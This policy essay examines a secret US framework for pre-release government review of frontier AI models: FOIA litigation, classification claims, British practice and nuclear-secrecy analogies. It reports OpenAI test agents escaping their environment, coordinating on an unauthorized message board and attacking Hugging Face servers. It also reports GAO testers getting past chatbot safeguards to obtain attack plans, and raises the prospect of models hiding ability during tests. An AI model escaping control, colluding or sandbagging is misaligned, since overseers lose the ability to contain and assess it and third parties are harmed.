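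The order leaves out some of the dangers that people mean when they say AI could threaten humanity. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described the order's purpose as giving the government an "early look" at powerful models. The order's stated aim is to confront threats "to our country", and its threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. The text would not cover a model that could help someone design a pandemic virus but was poor at hacking.

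According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a week after Trump signed the order that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented it. Senator Budd's office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), written that month, credits the centre with showing publicly how leading Chinese models compared with American ones.

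The government then intervened without a framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law, which nobody had used before to control access to an AI model. Within 90 minutes the company suspended two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. The department later let a few unnamed partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. This chronology comes from Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit group that wants the rules published. Developers would presumably consider the directive when deciding whether to join a voluntary review.

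### A framework known mainly from leaks

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete, but would not describe it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Observers expected to see the text because the order had classified the tests but not the framework. The official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

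The next day White House staff went through the document with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would receive the details, which left other companies, researchers and allied governments guessing. The main points leaked almost immediately. People briefed on the meetings told the reporters of Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that:

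- the framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to themselves) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly;
- it excludes open models, which anyone can download;
- during the review, developers would limit their own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it;
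- a mix of administration officials would carry out the review, not a single agency.

People familiar with the discussions also said that officials had encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions.

Citizens could debate several of these choices without seeing the test questions. The most obvious is the exclusion of open models, because a developer can switch off a closed model but can't recall an open one that people have copied. Another is the preference for nearly finished models. In July, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review shortly before release would come too late to prevent such an accident.

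The results of the reviews, like the rules, are hard to see. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish a review or disclose that one took place. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but the public had no account of the review except the company's own.

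People with quite different politics asked for the text, without success. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune (2026)). In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right had signed a letter asking for the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also wrote to the White House. In October, two Democratic senators demanded answers about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold (2026), *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

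### The lawsuit and the 30 records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to four agencies for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the legal authority for the programme. It did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold. *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the agencies to release whatever they could separate from exempt material and to justify each deletion. When no records arrived, Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

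The two sides reached an agreement that month, and the group narrowed its request. But on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, refused to produce the key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The office had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. It attached an index of the records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes in detail.

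| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; executive privileges |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Executive privileges |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model early, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; the cybersecurity statute; confidential business information |

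The earliest email in the index predates the finished framework by five weeks, so officials were approving partners before they had completed the rules for doing so. The government cited the draft order as its record on legal authority, and the index lists no separate legal opinion. It also lists nothing described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although that was one of the four categories in the narrowed request.

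### When did the framework become classified?

FOIA's national security exemption applies only to information properly classified under an executive order. By claiming the exemption for the framework, the government asserted that the document had been classified by the end of October, though one of its own officials had seemed to call it unclassified in August. Bot Mutiny's account of the letter and index gives no date for the classification, and no official appears to have announced one.

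The stated ground for secrecy is that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security. That phrase falls between the standards for Secret ("serious damage") and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"). It may be loose drafting, but it leaves even the classification level unclear.

Officials may have classified the framework in July, in which case the August remark was careless or referred to something else. Or they may have classified it after the remark. That would be lawful even after a FOIA request, if the document had not already been officially released and a senior official personally took part in or directed the decision. A third possibility is that only some passages are classified, although the government says it cannot separate any of the text for release. The meetings of 4 August are somewhat weak evidence against the first explanation, because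 everyone allowed to read a classified framework would have needed a clearance, but many large AI companies employ people who have one.

The other grounds vary in strength. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects warnings and defensive measures that companies share with the government, and it does not obviously cover a policy that the government wrote itself. The privilege for internal deliberation normally covers advice given before a decision, not the finished policy. A separate privilege protects communications with the president, but in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on global development, partly because officials had distributed it widely. That directive was unclassified, so the present case could depend on when the policy was classified and whether the classification is valid. The claim of business confidentiality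 is easier to accept, since the government says it took the partners' names from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence.

The government needs only one valid exemption to withhold a passage, and judges usually defer to officials about harm to national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

### New overseers and a bill

The public testing office has not recovered its old role. In November the Associated Press reported that the office still had no permanent leader and no longer published its research (N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish version of the story). Two former officials said the office, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Superintelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared political appointees would alter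 or suppress its findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it money and attention.

Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and has asked his science advisers for a report on risks. Clayton can bring together what the intelligence agencies know about foreign AI programmes. But those agencies routinely classify what they write, and they have the same incentive to withhold harmless material in a report on AI as in any other.

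A bill of 10 November would replace the voluntary arrangement with mandatory reviews. Congress would have to define publicly, at least in general terms, whom the law covers, although it could leave the exact threshold to a classified rule. Secrecy would be harder to defend because companies could no longer decline a review whose terms they dislike. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the next Congress, has promised early hearings on AI risks.

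### What secrecy could protect

The White House has argued that some of the evaluation has to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This argument is persuasive for the tests themselves. A realistic hacking test may contain an unpatched software flaw or a method that the NSA uses against foreign networks. Publishing a test also shows adversaries which kinds of attack the government can detect. Published questions can end up in the next model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory instead of skill.

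The exact threshold is a harder case, because a developer who knew it could train a model to score just below it or hide some of the model's ability during the test. But developers need to know roughly where the threshold is to prepare, and the order already allows officials to share assessments with them. If developers are the people most likely to game the threshold, keeping it secret only from everyone else achieves little.

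Defenders of tight security also point out that someone could steal a model's weights. A thief who copied them would have the finished system without repeating the training. Instructions for storing a model during the review might help an intruder, and a list of trusted partners would show where else to look for a copy. These are good reasons to delete addresses, technical details and perhaps names, but not to keep the public from knowing whether the framework covers open models or who makes the final decision.

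A report released on 18 November by the GAO, Congress's auditor, shows how officials can publish a finding and keep the method secret. Its investigators tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, two in a scenario involving an explosive device and two in one involving an attack on the power grid. They got past the safeguards and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours per platform. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that, with help from outside sources, they assembled attack plans they judged largely viable. The GAO withheld the prompts and the techniques that defeated the safeguards.

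The companies could still respond. Anthropic objected that there were too few trials to establish statistical significance or compare the platforms, and the GAO agreed. OpenAI asked where some details of the plans had come from. Readers therefore learned about the danger and the limits of the evidence without receiving instructions for an attack.

### Favouritism and unchecked error

A government that decides who receives a powerful model early can reward its friends. A bank with early access can repair its systems before its competitors do, and a software company can start building products first. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the administration has a record of playing companies off against one another and of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Allen wrote for the group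 that is suing, and no published evidence shows that officials chose partners corruptly. But officials who choose fairly can't prove it while the criteria and the partners' names are secret.

Three of the companies under review also helped shape the rules. That may have been sensible, because they know the technology, but it gave them influence that smaller developers, independent researchers and the public did not have. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' comments weakened the framework, because they cannot compare the draft with the final text.

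Sissela Bok's worry about error applies here too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government's tests fail to detect a dangerous ability in one model out of five. If a second team uses different methods and is equally fallible, the chance that both miss it is:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If government testers and a second team each miss a dangerous ability in one model in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in one model in 25. If the second team unknowingly repeats the government's approach, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could stay close to one in five. Outside evaluators could avoid this without seeing the test questions if the government described which abilities its tests cover and how long the testers worked on each. They would then know where else to look.

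Protect Democracy contrasts the framework with what happened after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks. METR and Redwood Research, two independent evaluation groups, released their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of what the AI agents did. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had invited the two groups, so the oversight was not fully independent. Even so, other developers could study the failure, though they could not tell whether the government's review tests for anything similar.

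### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, publishes the kind of result that the American order classifies. Its first technical results, in May 2024, included cyber tests of several unnamed models. Later that year the institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly published tests of two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The institute also gives away the software it uses to run many of its tests, but it does not publish everything it learns.

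American officials thus once considered it safe to publish cyber results for named models. A defender of the new policy could reply that the models of 2024 were poor at hacking, so a report on them revealed little worth protecting. But Britain has kept publishing cyber results as models have improved, and no one has publicly traced an attack to one of its reports. This is only weak evidence that publishing is safe, because attackers would be unlikely to reveal what had helped them.

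The two systems also do different jobs. The British institute measures what models can do and has no legal power to stop a release. The NSA's determination places a model in a category that affects who may use it first. A government might reasonably keep more of the NSA's process confidential, but the case for publishing the criteria is also stronger there because the decision can favor some companies over others. Openness doesn't guarantee independence either, since the British institute depends on companies for early access and so has a reason not to offend them.

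Funding may be as important as policy in explaining why the American centre publishes less than its British counterpart. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British centre's budget, according to N+. Even with permission to publish, it might not match Britain's output.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

The closest American precedent for the June order is the law that made nuclear data secret from its creation, as "Restricted Data". But the government built the first atomic bombs, whereas private companies build frontier models and sell access to them. No equivalent of Restricted Data exists for AI, and *Executive Order 13526* lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Officials can therefore keep less secret than the Atomic Energy Commission could. They can classify their own test results and rules, but generally not the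 model or what its developer already knows.

Developers also usually publish a system card with a major release. This report describes the model's abilities and safety tests, and often covers hacking and biological weapons. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish such information. The companies choose and describe many of the tests themselves, so a system card does not replace an independent review. But Americans in 1961 had no document from the bomb's makers describing its dangers, and they could not try the weapon themselves, as any customer can with a released model.

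Knowledge about AI spreads faster than knowledge about nuclear weapons did. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Secrecy about how a model works may therefore delay others by months, whereas nuclear secrecy sometimes delayed them by years. A delay of months can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software. That is the best argument for the 30-day review and early access for trusted partners, but the benefit comes from delaying the model's release, and publishing the rules would not shorten the delay.

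Open models further weaken the analogy with nuclear weapons. A state could publish a rough bomb design and still guard the plutonium needed to build the bomb, but someone who downloads an open model has the working system. If such a model passes the government's secret threshold, the test result may be confidential even though anyone can copy the model.

AI has no close equivalent of fissile material. Advanced chips are the closest, because training a frontier model takes very large numbers of them, only a few companies can make them, and the United States restricts their export. But ordinary data centres use the same chips, and using a chip does not consume it. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. In the material-and-design model, stealing the weights therefore removes most of the work of obtaining the material as well as the design. This makes protecting the weights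 more important than protecting a bomb design was against a state that had to make its own plutonium. Tacit knowledge also offers less protection, because a copied model works exactly as the original does, though the thief still needs engineers and machines to run it.

The comparison with 1949 works best for secrets about who decides. The public could not read the advice on the hydrogen bomb then, and in 2026 it cannot read the rules for reviewing AI or learn who benefits from them. Warnings about the threat are much more prominent this time. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research, and in September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Official secrecy has made the government's response to the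 threat hard to judge, although it has not kept the threat out of public debate.

### Company secrecy since GPT-2

Companies were withholding AI models long before the government reviewed them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for deception. It then released larger versions in stages. In August two recent computer science graduates said they had reproduced the full model. OpenAI released it in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the risks, but the graduates' work showed that outsiders could catch up within months.

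AI companies soon had commercial reasons for secrecy as well as safety ones. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. FOIA does not apply to private companies, and no rule requires them to open their files after 25 years, so a company's secret can last longer than a government's. Under the current framework, the government is using the companies' confidential customer lists as a reason to withhold its own records.

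### A government project behind tight security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI, wanted far more secrecy. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted AI systems much more intelligent than people by about 2030. He argued that whoever built them first would have a decisive military advantage, and that American companies protected their methods so badly that China could steal them. He expected the government to take over AI development by 2027 or 2028 with something like the Manhattan Project, and thought it should. Researchers would work in secure facilities, and the companies would have to protect the model weights and the discoveries that make training more efficient.

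Aschenbrenner supported this with the carbon measurement that Fermi withheld in 1940, which meant that German physicists did not correct their mistake. He also argued that stolen research would remove the time needed for caution. A country that leads by two years can stop for six months without losing its lead if a model behaves dangerously, but one that leads by two months probably can't. He hoped that a secure lead would later allow the United States to offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for limits on the technology, but he dismissed an early safety treaty as fanciful.

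Gideon Futerman replied in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) that Aschenbrenner's essay helps to create the race it claims to describe. The essay presents superintelligence as a danger to the free world if China builds it first, so American victory becomes the goal and slowing down looks like surrender. Futerman drew on Nathan Sears's work on how appeals to protect humanity, which Sears calls macrosecuritization, lose to appeals to protect the nation. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Futerman added that the argument for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence gave one state decisive power, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project or even start a war before it succeeded.

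The critics' point about rivals is stronger than their point about language. A closed government project would make it harder for China to see how far along the United States was, and a cautious Chinese government would assume the worst. But American and Chinese companies were already competing before Aschenbrenner wrote, so his essay cannot have created that competition. His critics also need an answer to theft, because a country that agrees to slow down will lose its lead anyway if others can steal its models. Verified limits on both sides would be an answer, but they require each government to know something about the other's work.

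The secrecy that emerged in 2026 satisfies neither side. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep model weights and training methods secret, and publishing a seven-page framework would reveal neither if officials removed any sensitive security details. His critics want rival governments to be able to judge what the United States is doing, and publication would at least show China and American allies which models the government examines and what it does with the results.
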